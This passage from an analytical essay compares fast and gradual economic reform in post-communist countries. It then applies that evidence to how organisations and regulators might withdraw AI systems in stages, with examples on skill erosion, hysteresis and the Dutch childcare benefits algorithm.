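Vietnam was similar enough to China for a useful comparison, with 77% of its workers in farming. It tried gradual reform from 1985 to 1988, and inflation got worse while growth stayed the same. In 1989 it freed prices across the board, devalued its currency by 450%, tightened credit and returned collective farms to families. It became a rice exporter that year. Popov notes in *Shock Therapy Versus Gradualism Reconsidered* that non-oil industry shrank by 6% in 1989 and did not grow in 1990, but GDP kept rising by 5 to 6% a year.

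Weber replies that southern Vietnam had joined the planned economy only in 1976, so planning had less time to become established there. She also doubts that China could have repeated a result that almost no other country achieved. Both points are reasonable, but if Vietnam escaped a slump because it had less planning to remove, that supports Sachs and Woo's view that starting conditions matter a great deal.

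### Comparing the countries statistically

Several economists have compared fast and slow reformers across all the post-communist countries, and the early results favoured fast reform. Stanley Fischer and Ratna Sahay concluded in 2000 that faster reformers recovered sooner and grew more. A 1996 study by Åslund, Boone and Johnson, cited by Sachs and Woo, found no link between the speed of reform and the size of the fall in output, but did find that fast reformers recovered earlier.

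Sachs and Woo also ran a regression comparing countries' average growth from 1989 to 1995 with their scores on an index of reform, allowing for how rich each country had been. Each extra point on the index went with 0.7 percentage points more growth a year. Scores ranged from 10 in Turkmenistan to 33 in Hungary and the Czech Republic, so the estimate implies a gap of about 16 percentage points a year between the extremes. Reform is unlikely to have caused all of that gap. The index measured how far reform had got by the end of the period, and a government whose economy was already recovering may have found it easier to keep reforming.

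Some slow reformers did much worse than others. Ukraine put off most of its reforms until late 1994, and its output kept falling until 1999. Uzbekistan, also a slow reformer, lost only 18% of its output between 1990 and 1995, while the three Baltic states, which reformed fastest in the former Soviet Union, lost between 36% and 60%. Uzbekistan may have had an easier start because it was mostly rural and could sell cotton and gold abroad.

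Challet and colleagues quote Fischer and Sahay's prediction that Uzbekistan and Belarus would grow more slowly than countries that had reformed more. It did not hold up well. According to Popov, both countries were producing more by 2004 or 2005 than in 1989, while most former Soviet republics were not. Both had authoritarian governments, though, which may have inflated their official figures.

Popov tried to explain the slump itself, using changes in GDP from 1989 to 1996 in 28 countries (earlier years for China). He measured how distorted each economy was before reform by adding up excess military spending, unusual patterns of industry and trade, and dependence on trade with other socialist countries. He also used inflation, income before reform, and the strength of the rule of law relative to democracy. This last measure is low in countries that held elections before they had reliable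 courts and police.

These factors account for 83% of the variation in output. When Popov added wars and the fall in government revenue, the figure rose to 91%. The speed of liberalisation made no significant difference in either case. Popov had already called speed a secondary issue and the strength of institutions the primary one in *Shock Therapy Versus Gradualism* (2000), and he repeated the argument in *The holy trinity of transition* (2022). By strong institutions he mainly means a state that can enforce its own rules, for example by collecting taxes and upholding contracts.

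A model with this many factors and only 28 countries can fit the data well by chance. More seriously, inflation, lost tax revenue and weak courts may themselves have resulted from reforming too fast, or from the slump. If sudden reform ruins a country's tax system and the lost revenue then reduces output, a regression that controls for revenue will understate the harm done by sudden reform. Popov's results are strong evidence that weak states suffered worse slumps, but weaker evidence that speed was harmless.

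### Countries did not choose their speed at random

Governments often reformed quickly because they were already in trouble. Polish prices were rising out of control in 1989, and by 1992 Russia's planners could no longer make firms deliver. China, which reformed gradually, faced no comparable emergency in 1978. A simple comparison of fast and gradual reformers will therefore make fast reform look more harmful than it was.

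Closeness to Western Europe also biases the comparison in the other direction, because it made fast reform easier and a good recovery more likely whatever the speed of reform. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

Popov (2007), in *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism*, dealt with this in two stages. He first estimated how fast a country's political circumstances would lead it to reform, then compared that predicted speed with the country's output. He found that faster liberalisation made the slump worse, but that further liberalisation helped once recovery had begun. The method works only if political circumstances affect output through the speed of reform alone. That is hard to believe here, because a government too weak to resist sudden reform is probably also too weak to collect taxes.

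### How fast is too fast?

Popov also gives a theoretical reason to expect fast transitions to cause harm. In a hypothetical economy, industries that can't survive at market prices produce 20% of output. Their machines are useless elsewhere, so better industries can grow only through new investment. If net investment is 10% of GDP and each unit of investment raises annual output by a third of a unit, new production can replace about 3.3% of GDP a year.

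If the government frees prices at once, the weak industries close, and output drops to 80% of its old level and takes seven years to recover. If the weak industries shrink by 30% a year, the economy loses 6% of its output in the first year and replaces about half of that, so the slump is mild and ends by the fifth year. If they shrink by 10% a year, which is how fast their old machines wear out in the example, the economy loses only 2% in the first year and there is no slump. Going more slowly than that would mean buying new machines for industries with no future.

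The example may make gradualism look better than it is in practice, because it assumes that dying industries do no harm while they stay open. Real dying industries can take workers, materials and credit that better firms need. In China, more than three-quarters of bank credit went to the state sector, although other firms and farms produced most of the growth. The example still shows why a country with more to replace, or less money to invest, has more reason to spread out the closures.

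### What a gradual transition needs

China's gradual reform did much less harm than Russia's sudden one, but Russia probably could not have copied it in 1992. By then the state could not enforce the old delivery quotas, so keeping the old prices would have sent more goods to private buyers and left state firms with even fewer supplies. A Soviet government might have had a better chance in the mid-1980s, if it had enforced the quotas and let firms sell anything above them freely. Even then, it would have lacked China's huge supply of farm workers and would have had to move people out of state jobs much earlier than China did.

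A state can also weaken itself during the transition. Popov (2009) observes in *Putting the Success Stories of the Postcommunist World into a Broader Perspective* that government spending fell as a share of GDP in both China and Russia. The fall did little damage to the state's ability to function in China, but it was ruinous in Russia. A government that plans to phase something out over ten years has to spend most of that time still paying the people who enforce the old rules, even though their jobs are due to disappear.

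Even China left some reforms unfinished. By 1993 the plan covered only about 5% of the value of farm and industrial output, but state firms employed 35 million more people than in 1978. Qian calls the reform of the largest state firms a "miserable failure" and blames the Communist Party's practice of appointing their managers. The dual track had won these firms' acceptance by guaranteeing that they would lose nothing, but it gave them no reason to agree when the government later needed them to shrink.

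## Does the order of steps decide whether a staged removal is completed?

A government that removes something in stages must win agreement more than once, and people who accepted the early steps may resist the later ones, as happened in China with its large state firms. Some economists think a government can avoid this problem by starting with steps that are likely to go well, because success wins support for the rest. Others have found that early steps can enrich people who then block the later ones.

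### The value of finding out early

*The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) models a large reform whose results nobody can predict, either for the country or for any one person. The government chooses the speed and order of the steps. Going in stages lets it see some of the results before it commits to the remaining steps. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later *option value*. It depends partly on the *reversal cost*, the cost of undoing a step.

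Suppose a full reform is equally likely to bring a gain of 50 or a loss of 70, and reversing it costs 60. If it goes badly, the government reverses it, because paying 60 is better than losing 70. On average the reform is worth (50 − 60) / 2 = −5, so a government that has to do everything at once should not attempt the reform.

Now suppose the government can start with a small step that brings a loss of 5 and shows whether the full reform would work. Reversing that step brings a further loss of 15. If the reform would work, the government completes it and gains 45 overall; if not, it reverses the step and loses 20 overall. On average the staged plan is worth (45 − 20) / 2 = 12.5. The full reform is no better than before, but the government now learns whether it works while the loss from going back is still small.

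A hospital group that wanted to remove an AI tool could do the same by starting with one hospital. If patients there had to wait much longer for treatment, the group would have to restore the tool in only one hospital, which would be far easier than restoring it in thirty.

Early steps can also change what people want. Dewatripont and Roland advise governments to choose an order that creates supporters for the later steps. In *Transition*, Roland (2003) explains that this works best when the reforms depend on one another. Voters then can't keep the first reform for long without the second, so those who gained from the first may accept an unpopular second reform rather than reverse the first. For instance, farmers who have profited from selling at market prices might support cuts to factory subsidies if those subsidies are causing inflation that erodes their profits.

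Similarly, a firm may put off investing when it doesn't know whether a reform will last, and Dewatripont and Roland show that gradual reform can weaken its reason to wait. In a working-paper version of the article, they add that early investment can make the reform harder to reverse, presumably because firms that have spent money on the new arrangements will defend them.

### When a first step doesn't help

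The staged plan in the example is worth 12.5 only because the first step gives a reliable answer and the government can act on it. Small changes to these assumptions make a large difference:

| What happens after the first step | Value of the staged plan |
|---|---|
| The government learns for certain whether the reform works | 12.5 |
| A new government may cancel the reform even after good news (30% chance) | 2.75 |
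| The answer is right only four times in five | 1.5 |
| The government learns nothing | −10 |

If the government learns nothing from the first step, it is 5 worse off and faces the same gamble as before. If the result of that step is sometimes wrong, the government will abandon some good reforms and continue some bad ones. In this example, the first step isn't worth taking unless its result is right at least 77% of the time.

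A successful trial removal of an AI system would be a poor guide to the full removal unless the trial site had to manage without outside help. If thirty hospitals use a tool, the first to switch it off can borrow nurses from its neighbours, but if all thirty switch it off, they can't borrow from one another.

The government also learns little if the halfway state collapses before the results are in, as it did when supplies leaked out of the Soviet plan. Even a temporary problem can look like failure. According to *Should price reform proceed gradually or in a "big bang?"*, speculation and hoarding help explain why shortages can seem to worsen early in a programme of price controls even though output is rising. Sellers who expect a controlled price to rise next month have a reason to keep their goods until then. Voters see empty shelves and may turn against a government whose reform is working.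 The paper presents this as a strong argument against freeing prices gradually.

Waiting for the trial's result can also do too much harm. In the example, the staged plan is worth 17.5 units more than doing everything at once, before counting the harm the old system does during the trial. If that harm is 2 units a month, a nine-month trial adds 18 units, and the government would lose less by doing everything at once.

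### Why a majority may reject a reform that would help it

Suppose 100 people vote on a reform that will make 60 of them $20 richer and the other 40 $20 poorer. If everyone knew which group they were in, the reform would pass. But only 40 of the winners know who they are, because they already work in industries that will grow. The other 60 people know that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, but not which. Each of them expects to lose about $6.67, so all 60 vote against it.

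The example comes from *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991), which shows that this can happen even when voters are rational and not afraid of risk. Voters can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose 10 people know they will gain $30, and the other 90 know that 20 of them will gain $30 and 70 will lose $6.70, but not which ones. Each of the 90 expects to gain about $1.50, so all 100 people vote for the reform, and 70 of them regret it.

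Those 70 can repeal the reform at the next vote. But voters who reject a reform never find out who would have gained, so they have no new reason to change their minds. Voters can therefore undo a bad reform more easily than they can reconsider a good one they rejected, which creates a *status quo bias*.

Fernandez and Rodrik use their model to explain why businesses in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey opposed opening up to foreign trade, then became its strongest defenders after authoritarian governments imposed it. The pattern fits the model, but these four countries are the best-known successes, so they don't show how often opponents of a reform turned out to be right.

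A trial lets some people discover that they gain from a reform, which ought to help, but it can also frighten everyone else. Willems (2012) shows this in a chapter of *Essays on optimal experimentation* based on joint work with Sweder van Wijnbergen. Suppose people know that a reform will benefit 68 out of 100 of them and hurt the other 32 by the same amount. The government reforms one workplace after another, and the first 37 people affected all gain. Of the 63 still waiting, 31 will gain and 32 will lose, so all 63 now have a reason to oppose the rest of the reform, and they are a majority.

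This counts against the advice to start where success is most likely. If a ministry takes an AI tool away from its best-prepared offices first, the remaining offices can infer that they are the most likely to struggle. Willems finds that the effect is stronger when people believe the government chose the order strategically. It is weaker when they don't know how many losers to expect, because early successes then suggest there will be few. A ministry could reduce the suspicion by including some badly prepared offices in the first group, which would also make the trial more informative.

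Willems's real-world example is Slovakia, where voters removed the reforming government of Mikuláš Dzurinda in 2006 even though the economy was growing by 6.3% a year and unemployment had fallen from around 20% to 10.6% in four years. Governments lose elections for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence for the theory.

Voters may also have less power to stop a reform than these examples suggest. Dewatripont and Roland (1992) modelled a government that wants an industry to shed workers and make the rest work harder. If the government decides what people vote on, it can win a majority for a plan that leaves the majority worse off over time. It does this by threatening to form a different majority at the next vote, so workers who expect to be outvoted then may accept poor terms now. A government might get a removal approved this way, but people who have given in to a threat may not cooperate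 with the practical work.

### The people who do well halfway

*Winners Take All* (Hellman, 1998) found that voters punished politicians for post-communist reforms, but that the reforms usually survived. Most economists had expected the losers from reform to be the main political threat to it, because they thought conditions would get worse before they got better and voters would take revenge before the benefits arrived.

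Voters removed reforming governments in Hungary, Poland, Slovakia, Bulgaria, Estonia and Lithuania. Hellman checked what happened next, using World Bank scores that run from 0 to 1 for free prices, free trade and freedom to start a business. Between 1989 and 1994, the scores fell only in Bulgaria and Slovakia, and only from 0.9 to 0.8. Privatisation slowed in some countries, but socialist governments in Hungary and Lithuania brought in tough measures to stabilise their economies.

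Hellman blames the early winners for most of the obstruction. In some countries, managers of state firms could buy oil and gas at low domestic prices and sell them abroad at world prices. Free trade made this possible, but free domestic prices would have ended it, so these managers had reason to support the trade reform already in place and oppose price reform. Other managers took cheap state credit meant to keep factories running and lent it out at high interest. Bankers who profited from distorted markets opposed efforts to stabilise the economy, and local officials kept new competitors out of their regions.

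These people wanted reform to stop at the point where they earned most from it, not a return to communism. Hellman calls this a *partial reform equilibrium*. They were few and rich, and each had a lot to lose, so they found it easier to organise than the millions who each bore a small share of the losses.

If Hellman is right, half-reformed countries should have had larger losses, and larger gains for a few people. He divided the countries that had avoided war into four groups by how far they had freed their economies. For inequality, he used the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of how unevenly a country's income is spread.

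| Progress of reform | Average fall in GDP, 1989 to 1994 | Rise in inequality, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 19% | 18% |
| High intermediate | 35% | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 43% | 53% |
| Slow | 28% | 30% |

The two middle groups did worst on both measures. They had also reformed most unevenly, with good progress in some areas and little in others. The richest fifth's share of income rose by 7.8 percentage points in the high intermediate group and by 2.8 points among the advanced reformers. In Russia it rose by 20 points.

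The table fits Hellman's theory, but he acknowledges that it can't prove causation. Closeness to Western Europe and easier starting conditions could explain part of the pattern. A weak state might also have left reforms unfinished, let insiders grow rich and lost control of the economy, even if the insiders blocked nothing. Hellman's best evidence against the usual view is how rarely reforms were reversed after voters removed the reformers from office.

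Hellman also found that reform had gone further in countries with more political rights and broader coalition governments. He concludes that giving the losers a say helps restrain the winners. His conclusion seems to conflict with Popov's finding that output fell further in countries that held elections before they had reliable courts and police. Both could be right if votes restrain the winners only where the state can enforce the laws that voters want.

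A staged removal of an AI system could create winners of this kind too. Suppose a regulator orders ten banks to stop using a model but exempts two of them until they find replacements. The exempt banks can process loans faster than the other eight and take their customers, so they have a reason to keep reporting that no replacement is good enough. A contractor paid by the month to run the old and new systems side by side also has no reason to hurry.

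### Does speed prevent a reversal?

Roland points out in *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* that supporters of fast and gradual reform both want changes that nobody can undo. Those who favour speed want to make it hard for the next government to reverse the reforms. Quick privatisation, for example, creates owners who will fight to keep their property. Gradualists instead try to win new supporters at each stage.

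Speed can prevent a return to the old system without helping to complete the new one. Hellman describes state managers who became owners of their firms. They did not want to give the firms back to the state, but they also obstructed further reform by preventing the creation of effective rules for how companies are run.

Making a reform irreversible is also a mistake if the reform turns out badly. In the earlier example, a government that did everything at once could limit its loss to 60 by going back. If it had made going back impossible, it would lose 70, and the reform would be worth −10 on average instead of −5. Making reversal harder protects bad reforms as well as good ones, so a government should keep the first step easy to undo until it knows the result, and only then make it harder to go back.

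The best argument for speed is that some reforms are politically impossible one at a time. Suppose three industries each receive a subsidy. Each would lose 10 if its own subsidy ended, but gain 6 for each of the other two that ended. If all three subsidies end together, each industry gains 2. If they end one after another, the last industry will already have gained 12 and will block the cut to its own subsidy. The second industry expects this and blocks its own cut, and so does the first.

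Martinelli and Tommasi (1997), in *Sequencing of Economic Reforms in the Presence of Political Constraints*, reach a similar conclusion with a model meant to explain why several Latin American countries chose radical reform. They find that only far-reaching reforms have a chance of succeeding when interest groups can veto changes and the government can't bind itself in advance. If the government could guarantee that the third subsidy would end, the first two industries would have less to fear from going first.

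Roland objects that the usual case for fast reform contradicts itself. If reforms depend on one another, a half-finished reform is unstable and the country has to go forward or back, so it can't also get stuck halfway. But a halfway state can be bad for the country as a whole and still last for years if the people with the power to end it are doing well under it. In that case, whether they can block the next step matters more than how many steps the government plans.

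### What it takes to finish

These arguments suggest that, to complete a staged removal, the government should fix the dates in advance, compensate those who lose from it, make sure nobody profits from stopping halfway, and have the replacement working before it removes the old system.

Dates matter because switching takes money and effort. Fernandez and Rodrik show that people may not switch if they expect a reform to be temporary. The Pentagon staff who put off replacing Claude had a deadline but doubted that the ban would last. The removal still went through, with rival models ready to take over. The government can set a date and still let the results of the first step change the plan, if it announces the test along with the date. It might say that twenty more hospitals will lose the tool on 1 March unless deaths in the first ten rise above a stated level. Hospitals can then prepare for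 March, and those who want to keep the tool have to show that the removal failed the test.

Compensation can turn opponents into supporters. In Fernandez and Rodrik's first example, the government could take $14 from each of the 60 winners and pay $21 to each of the 40 losers, leaving every winner $6 better off and every loser $1 better off. But once the reform was in place, the winners would be a majority and could vote to stop the payments. People who foresee this will want the money before they give up the old system, or in a fund that later governments can't touch.

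Paying people to leave in stages can also encourage them to wait for a better offer. Suppose 60 workers in a factory would leave for $10,000 each and 40 would leave only for $30,000. Offering everyone $30,000 would cost $3 million. Offering $10,000 this year and $30,000 next year would cost only $1.8 million, but workers who expect the second offer will turn down the first. Dewatripont and Roland (1991), in *The Virtues of Gradualism and Legitimacy in the Transition*, find that gradualism can still be the best choice when paying everybody to leave is too expensive and the government can't commit itself to a plan. A government that can commit should avoid offers that rise over time. It could, for example, pay a hospital more for giving up an AI tool in the first year than in the second.

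Compensation probably matters more for starting a removal than for finishing it. If Hellman is right, the people most likely to stop it partway will be those who profit from the delay, and paying them off would be expensive because the payment would have to exceed those profits. It is cheaper to prevent the profits. The regulator in the banking example could charge the two exempt banks a fee that rises each month, and pay the contractor a fixed sum on completion.

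Putting a replacement in place before the removal prevents a collapse while the removal is only half done, but it also gives people who prefer the old system a way to keep it. They usually run the tests, and they can keep finding faults in the new system for years. Suppliers may also delay building a replacement until they are sure customers will have to buy it. Setting a deadline for the replacement as well as the removal would solve some of these problems, particularly if someone other than the current users decides whether the replacement works. The replacement only has to work well enough to make removing the old system better than keeping it, so it can be worse in some respects.

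## Why does removing a system not bring back what it replaced?

Hysteresis, the persistence of an effect after its cause has gone, can make a shutdown harmful. Adopting a system can change an organisation in ways that even a slow and careful removal will not reverse. For example, if a translation agency laid off its translators when it bought an AI system, and some have since retired or changed careers while nobody has trained successors, removing the system will not restore the agency's former staff.

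A sudden stop can also do damage that remains after the system is running again. Suppose a shop takes all its payments through an AI system and has enough cash to survive six weeks without sales. The shop would lose some money if the system stopped for two weeks, but if it stopped for eight, the shop would have closed by the time the system returned.

Small losses that last can add up to more than a large, brief one. A firm whose output halves for a month loses half a month's output. If it then produces 2% less for five years because some customers never came back, it loses another 1.2 months' output.

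### How long does an effect have to last?

Economists also have a stricter definition of hysteresis. Suppose unemployment rises 8 percentage points above its usual level. If half of the gap remains after each year, it falls to 4 points after one year and 2 points after two, and has almost disappeared after ten. If the whole gap remains each year, unemployment stays 8 points higher until something else changes it, and there is no usual level for it to return to. Only the second case meets the strict definition. *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem* (Blanchard and Summers, 1986) gives this definition but uses the word more loosely, for cases where nearly all of the gap remains.

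In estimates based on about a century of data, 93% of a gap in British unemployment remained after a year, compared with 90% in the United States. At those rates, about 3.9 points of an 8-point rise would remain after ten years in Britain, and 2.8 points in the United States. Most of this persistence came from a few large shifts, such as Britain's move to high unemployment between 1920 and 1940.

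### Why a firm may keep a system it would not buy today

Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) showed that one-off costs can make a firm's choices depend on its past. The model is about firms that enter and leave a market, but the reasoning also applies to a firm that adopts an AI system and later considers dropping it.

Suppose a firm pays people 100 a year to do a task. Installing AI would cost 200, and rebuilding the team after disbanding it would cost 300. At 10% interest, these one-time costs are equivalent to 20 and 30 a year. AI is therefore worth installing only if it costs less than 80 a year to run, but a firm that already uses AI will go back to people only if the AI costs more than 130 a year. If running the AI costs between 80 and 130 a year, the firm keeps whichever it already has.

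| Yearly cost of running the AI | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| 90 | Keeps its people |
| 75 | Installs AI |
| 90 | Keeps the AI |
| 125 | Keeps the AI |
| 135 | Rebuilds the team |
| 90 | Keeps its people |

The AI costs 90 in three of the cases in this table, but the firm uses it in only one of them. When the AI costs 125, the firm pays a quarter more than its old team cost because rebuilding the team would cost even more.

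These thresholds assume that the firm expects today's cost to last. Uncertainty widens the gap between them, because a firm that waits can avoid an expensive step it might regret. Suppose the AI costs 140 this year, and from next year will cost either 90 or 190 for good, with equal chances. Going back to people now would save 40 a year on average, which is worth 400 today, or 100 after paying 300 to rebuild the team. If the firm waits a year, it can rebuild the team only if the cost rises to 190. It would then gain 600, and an even chance of that gain next year is worth about 273 today. The firm therefore keeps the AI, although 140 is above the threshold.

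Similar reasoning makes firms slower to adopt AI in the first place. Dixit found that the effect was significant even when the one-off costs were small. Pentagon staff reasoned in much the same way when they put off replacing Claude, expecting the ban to end.

*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* finds that higher one-off costs tend to widen the gap, but the effect of greater volatility depends on the kind of uncertainty. It also finds that established firms are more likely to leave a market when changes last longer. In the example, if the AI's cost jumps to 180 for good, going back to people saves 80 a year and recovers the 300, with interest, in about five years. If the cost will fall again after two years, going back would save at most 160 by then, so the firm keeps the AI.

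A disbanded team also resembles the advertising and dealer networks in *Perishable Investment and Hysteresis in Capital Formation*, which quickly become worthless when a firm stops using them. Firms that know this are slow to enter a market and slow to leave it. Managers who saw their staff the same way would be slow to disband a team. If they assume they can rehire people at any time, they leave the 300 out of their calculations and disband the team too early.

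Rebuilding may cost more than 300 if many firms have to do it at once. If competition for scarce staff doubles the cost to 600, each firm will keep its AI until the AI costs more than 160 a year. The thresholds also leave out any danger to outsiders, so a firm may keep a cheap system that is hazardous to everyone else.

### Unemployment that outlasts a slump

Blanchard and Summers tried to explain why unemployment in Western Europe was still high in the mid-1980s. British unemployment averaged 1.9% from 1961 to 1970 but was 12.0% in 1985. In West Germany it rose from 0.8% to 8.4% over the same period. Expensive oil, slower productivity growth and tight economic policy could explain the rise, but standard theories implied that unemployment should then have fallen again.

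Blanchard and Summers doubted that scrapped machines or low investment had left firms unable to employ everyone. Investment had also collapsed in the 1930s, yet employment recovered quickly in several countries once they began to rearm. Many countries reached full employment after the Second World War, even though the war had left them with much less civilian equipment.

Blanchard and Summers took the loss of skills more seriously. People who are out of work for a long time get no practice, may give up looking, and can't show employers how good they are. But Blanchard and Summers doubted that this could explain all of the persistence of unemployment. Early retirement, for example, takes people out of the labour force, so they no longer count as unemployed. It is also unclear why people would retire for good because of a slump they expected to be temporary.

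Blanchard and Summers preferred an explanation based on who bargains over wages. Suppose a firm with 100 workers lays off ten in a slump. When demand recovers, the remaining 90 can push wages up to the point where the firm wants to employ only 90 people. The ten who lost their jobs have no say. In their model, a temporary shock can reduce employment permanently if workers lose their say along with their jobs, but employment recovers straight away if laid-off workers keep their say for good. A shorter paper, *Hysteresis in Unemployment* (Blanchard and Summers, 1986), also discusses theories in which the long-term unemployed do much less to hold wages down than people who have just lost their jobs.

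An organisation that removes an AI system could face a similar problem. The remaining staff may prefer overtime pay to new colleagues, and the people it laid off are no longer there to argue for restoring their jobs.

Temporary events can have good lasting effects too. Blanchard and Summers cite research on American women who worked during the Second World War. In 1950, women who had been old enough to work during the war were more likely to be in the labour force than earlier trends predicted, while those who had been too young were less likely. A general change in attitudes to working women would probably have affected both groups, so the difference suggests that the experience of working mattered.

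### Do recessions leave permanent damage?

Interest in hysteresis revived after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Cerra, Fatás and Saxena (2023) review the research in *Hysteresis and Business Cycles* and note that GDP in advanced economies stayed far below its earlier trend for more than a decade. *Estimating Hysteresis Effects* finds that some American recessions permanently reduced employment and investment. More people stayed unemployed for a long time or left the labour force, and the least productive workers suffered most. Output per worker hardly changed, so the lasting loss came mainly from fewer people working.

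A country can fall below its old trend for other reasons, such as an ageing population. The trend may also have been too optimistic if the economy was booming before the crisis. Cerra and Saxena answer part of this objection in an earlier study. They point out that output followed a similar path in other countries after the crisis, so causes peculiar to the United States can't be the whole explanation. Equitable Growth's *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, which quotes that study, also includes a commentator's view that hysteresis (lasting damage from a recession) after 2007 to 2009 was much smaller than the commentator had once feared, but still much bigger than zero.

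This is good evidence that a severe disruption can do damage that outlasts it, but the damage is not always permanent. The wartime recoveries suggest that strong demand can bring people back into work quickly. If so, the lasting harm from an AI shutdown would depend largely on how many people lost their jobs and how many firms closed while the system was off.

### An accounting firm that lost its software

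*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. From 2008 to 2015, the firm used specialised software to keep track of its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. It then dropped the software to simplify its computer systems, and discovered that its accountants could no longer do the work without it.

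The work is harder than it sounds because a company may record an asset's yearly loss of value differently in its accounts and its tax return. For example, it might write €20,000 off a machine in its accounts and €25,000 in its tax return, a difference of €5,000. Someone has to track these differences for every asset, every year, because an old mistake is very hard to trace.

The software did the calculations and filled in the tax forms, so the accountants gradually stopped checking them. One pasted the software's suggested answers into replies to the tax office. Another stopped paying attention in training sessions because the software already accounted for new rules. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. Two had joined at about the time the software arrived and had never learned the harder parts of the job.

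Nobody noticed because the software worked so well. Once-common errors disappeared, and the tax office asked fewer questions. The firm had made one accountant responsible for keeping the others' knowledge up to date, but it didn't test what they knew or require them to attend outside courses. Managers chose the new system without realising how much the old one did.

The accountant responsible for the staff's knowledge disliked the decision to replace the old system and left soon afterwards. The others asked for features in the new system but could not list everything it needed to do. According to *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), the firm left out what people had called a "luxury feature", which turned out to allocate the differences between accounts and tax. Several months later, or a year later by one accountant's recollection,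 people noticed that the figures didn't match, and clients asked how they could trust the firm.

The firm had to hire consultants from the old software's supplier to correct the figures. The accountants studied tax law and the old manual, and worked backwards from old reports to find out how the software had produced them. Managers arranged workshops, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write down what they learned. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving. The firm then tried to automate some of the repetitive work again.

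The firm recovered under fairly good conditions. The supplier was still in business, the accountants could still open old client records, and the head of the department knew the work well. But the firm made its recovery harder by removing the software before checking what its staff could do.

The study covers only one firm and is based on interviews, not tests of anyone's skills. Accountants who resented the extra work had a reason to dwell on how hard it was. The missing allocations are stronger evidence, because people outside the firm noticed the errors. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and blamed complacency for the trouble. He may be right, since seven years of faster and more accurate work could be worth two difficult years afterwards, particularly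 if better training would have prevented most of the difficulty.

### What a withdrawn AI system leaves behind

Lost skills are one of six things that can remain after an organisation withdraws an AI system, according to Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*. He proposes a question to detect each of them:

| What remains | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| Lost skills | Could staff do the original task competently today? |
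| Old procedures | Does the work still assume that the system's output exists? |
| Contaminated data | Do current records contain the system's classifications? |
| Distrust | Are outsiders still sceptical, even if the system never affected them? |
| Unclear responsibility | Can the organisation name someone responsible for putting things right? |
| Unrepaired harm | Are particular people still suffering from the system's decisions? |

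Procedures built around a system can remain after it is removed because nobody thinks to change them. A hospital might withdraw a system that scored patients' risk but keep an admission form that requires a score, so nurses make one up. Data can also carry a system's mistakes into its replacement. If a bank's old model wrongly labelled some customers as risky and the bank trains a new model on those records, the new model may learn to reject the same people.

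Frimpong's best-documented case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019, the tax administration used a learning algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent claims, and the algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. The authorities wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud and often made them repay tens of thousands of euros. In more than 1,600 cases, youth-protection services took children from their homes after the families got into difficulty. The government resigned in January 2021, well after the tax administration had stopped using the algorithm. According to reports that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

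The algorithm caused this harm while it was in use, so the case is an argument for stopping such systems sooner. Of the six items, the loss of skills and old procedures does most to make a shutdown disruptive. The others mainly show that a shutdown doesn't undo what a system has already done. There is little evidence about most withdrawn systems. Frimpong discusses a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it marked down women's applications, but he acknowledges that no public record shows how the tool affected Amazon's hiring afterwards.

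Frimpong recommends that an organisation save a record of the system's decisions before withdrawing it, then check its data, procedures and staff, and name someone to deal with whatever remains. Organisations have a reason not to do this, because the records could be used against them in court. He therefore thinks regulators or large customers would have to require it, and that people who report problems honestly would need some legal protection.

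### What comes back first?

Software is usually the fastest to restore, if someone has kept a copy and the machines to run it. Procedures take longer, but staff who know how the work should be done can rewrite them in weeks or months.

How long people take to recover skills depends on whether they had them before and kept using any of them. The Norwegian doctors who had kept doing colonoscopies themselves showed no clear loss when their AI tool was removed, while the accountants needed about two years to recover. Those who had never learned the work had to start from the beginning.

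No one can predict how long trust will take to return, and an organisation can't restore it alone. But some loss of trust may be useful. Customers who have been through a sudden shutdown may keep a second supplier after the system returns, which would make the next shutdown less harmful.

Training new specialists can take longest of all. Rohde warns that the apprenticeships through which people acquire undocumented knowledge are slow to rebuild. The worst shortage may also come long after the shutdown. Suppose a country has 1,000 specialists who each train for eight years and then work for thirty, so about 33 retire and 33 qualify every year. AI takes over much of their work, and for ten years nobody starts training. The country then switches the AI off and immediately begins to train people at twice the old rate. It has about 930 specialists at the shutdown, but only about 670 eight years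 later, when the first new trainees qualify.

On the day of the shutdown, the country still has about 933 specialists, because people who were already in training continued to qualify for the first eight years. But nobody new will qualify for another eight years, and by then only about 667 will be left. Getting back to 1,000 will take ten more years after that. A government that counted its specialists on the day of the shutdown would find a loss of 7%, but the loss will grow to a third over the next eight years.

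## How far does this evidence apply to AI?

An important similarity between central planning and an embedded AI system is that many organisations arrange their work around something none of them controls. But planners told firms what to deliver and to whom, whereas most AI systems do work inside a firm. Shutting down an AI system is also easier to reverse, quicker and sometimes far more urgent than ending a planned economy.

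### Where the comparison holds

For most of today's AI tools, the disorganization that did so much damage in the former Soviet Union is a poor guide to the effects of a shutdown. When Soviet planning broke down, a tractor factory could lose its steel because nobody but the planners had the job of matching it with a mill. If a factory loses the AI model that drafts its orders, it still knows its suppliers, its contracts are still valid and the courts can still enforce them. Its staff will place orders more slowly, but the supply chain should survive.

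The comparison is closer where AI agents do the matching. Suppose all the freight companies in a country let agents running on the same model bid for loads and book drivers. If the model stops, the lorries and the goods are still there, but nobody knows which lorry should collect which load. Staged decommissioning would help, because human dispatchers could take over one region while the agents kept handling the others.

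A lack of substitutes is a problem in both cases. A hospital, for example, may have only one model it is allowed to use with patients' records. This too favours removal in stages, if someone uses the extra time to build or approve a substitute.

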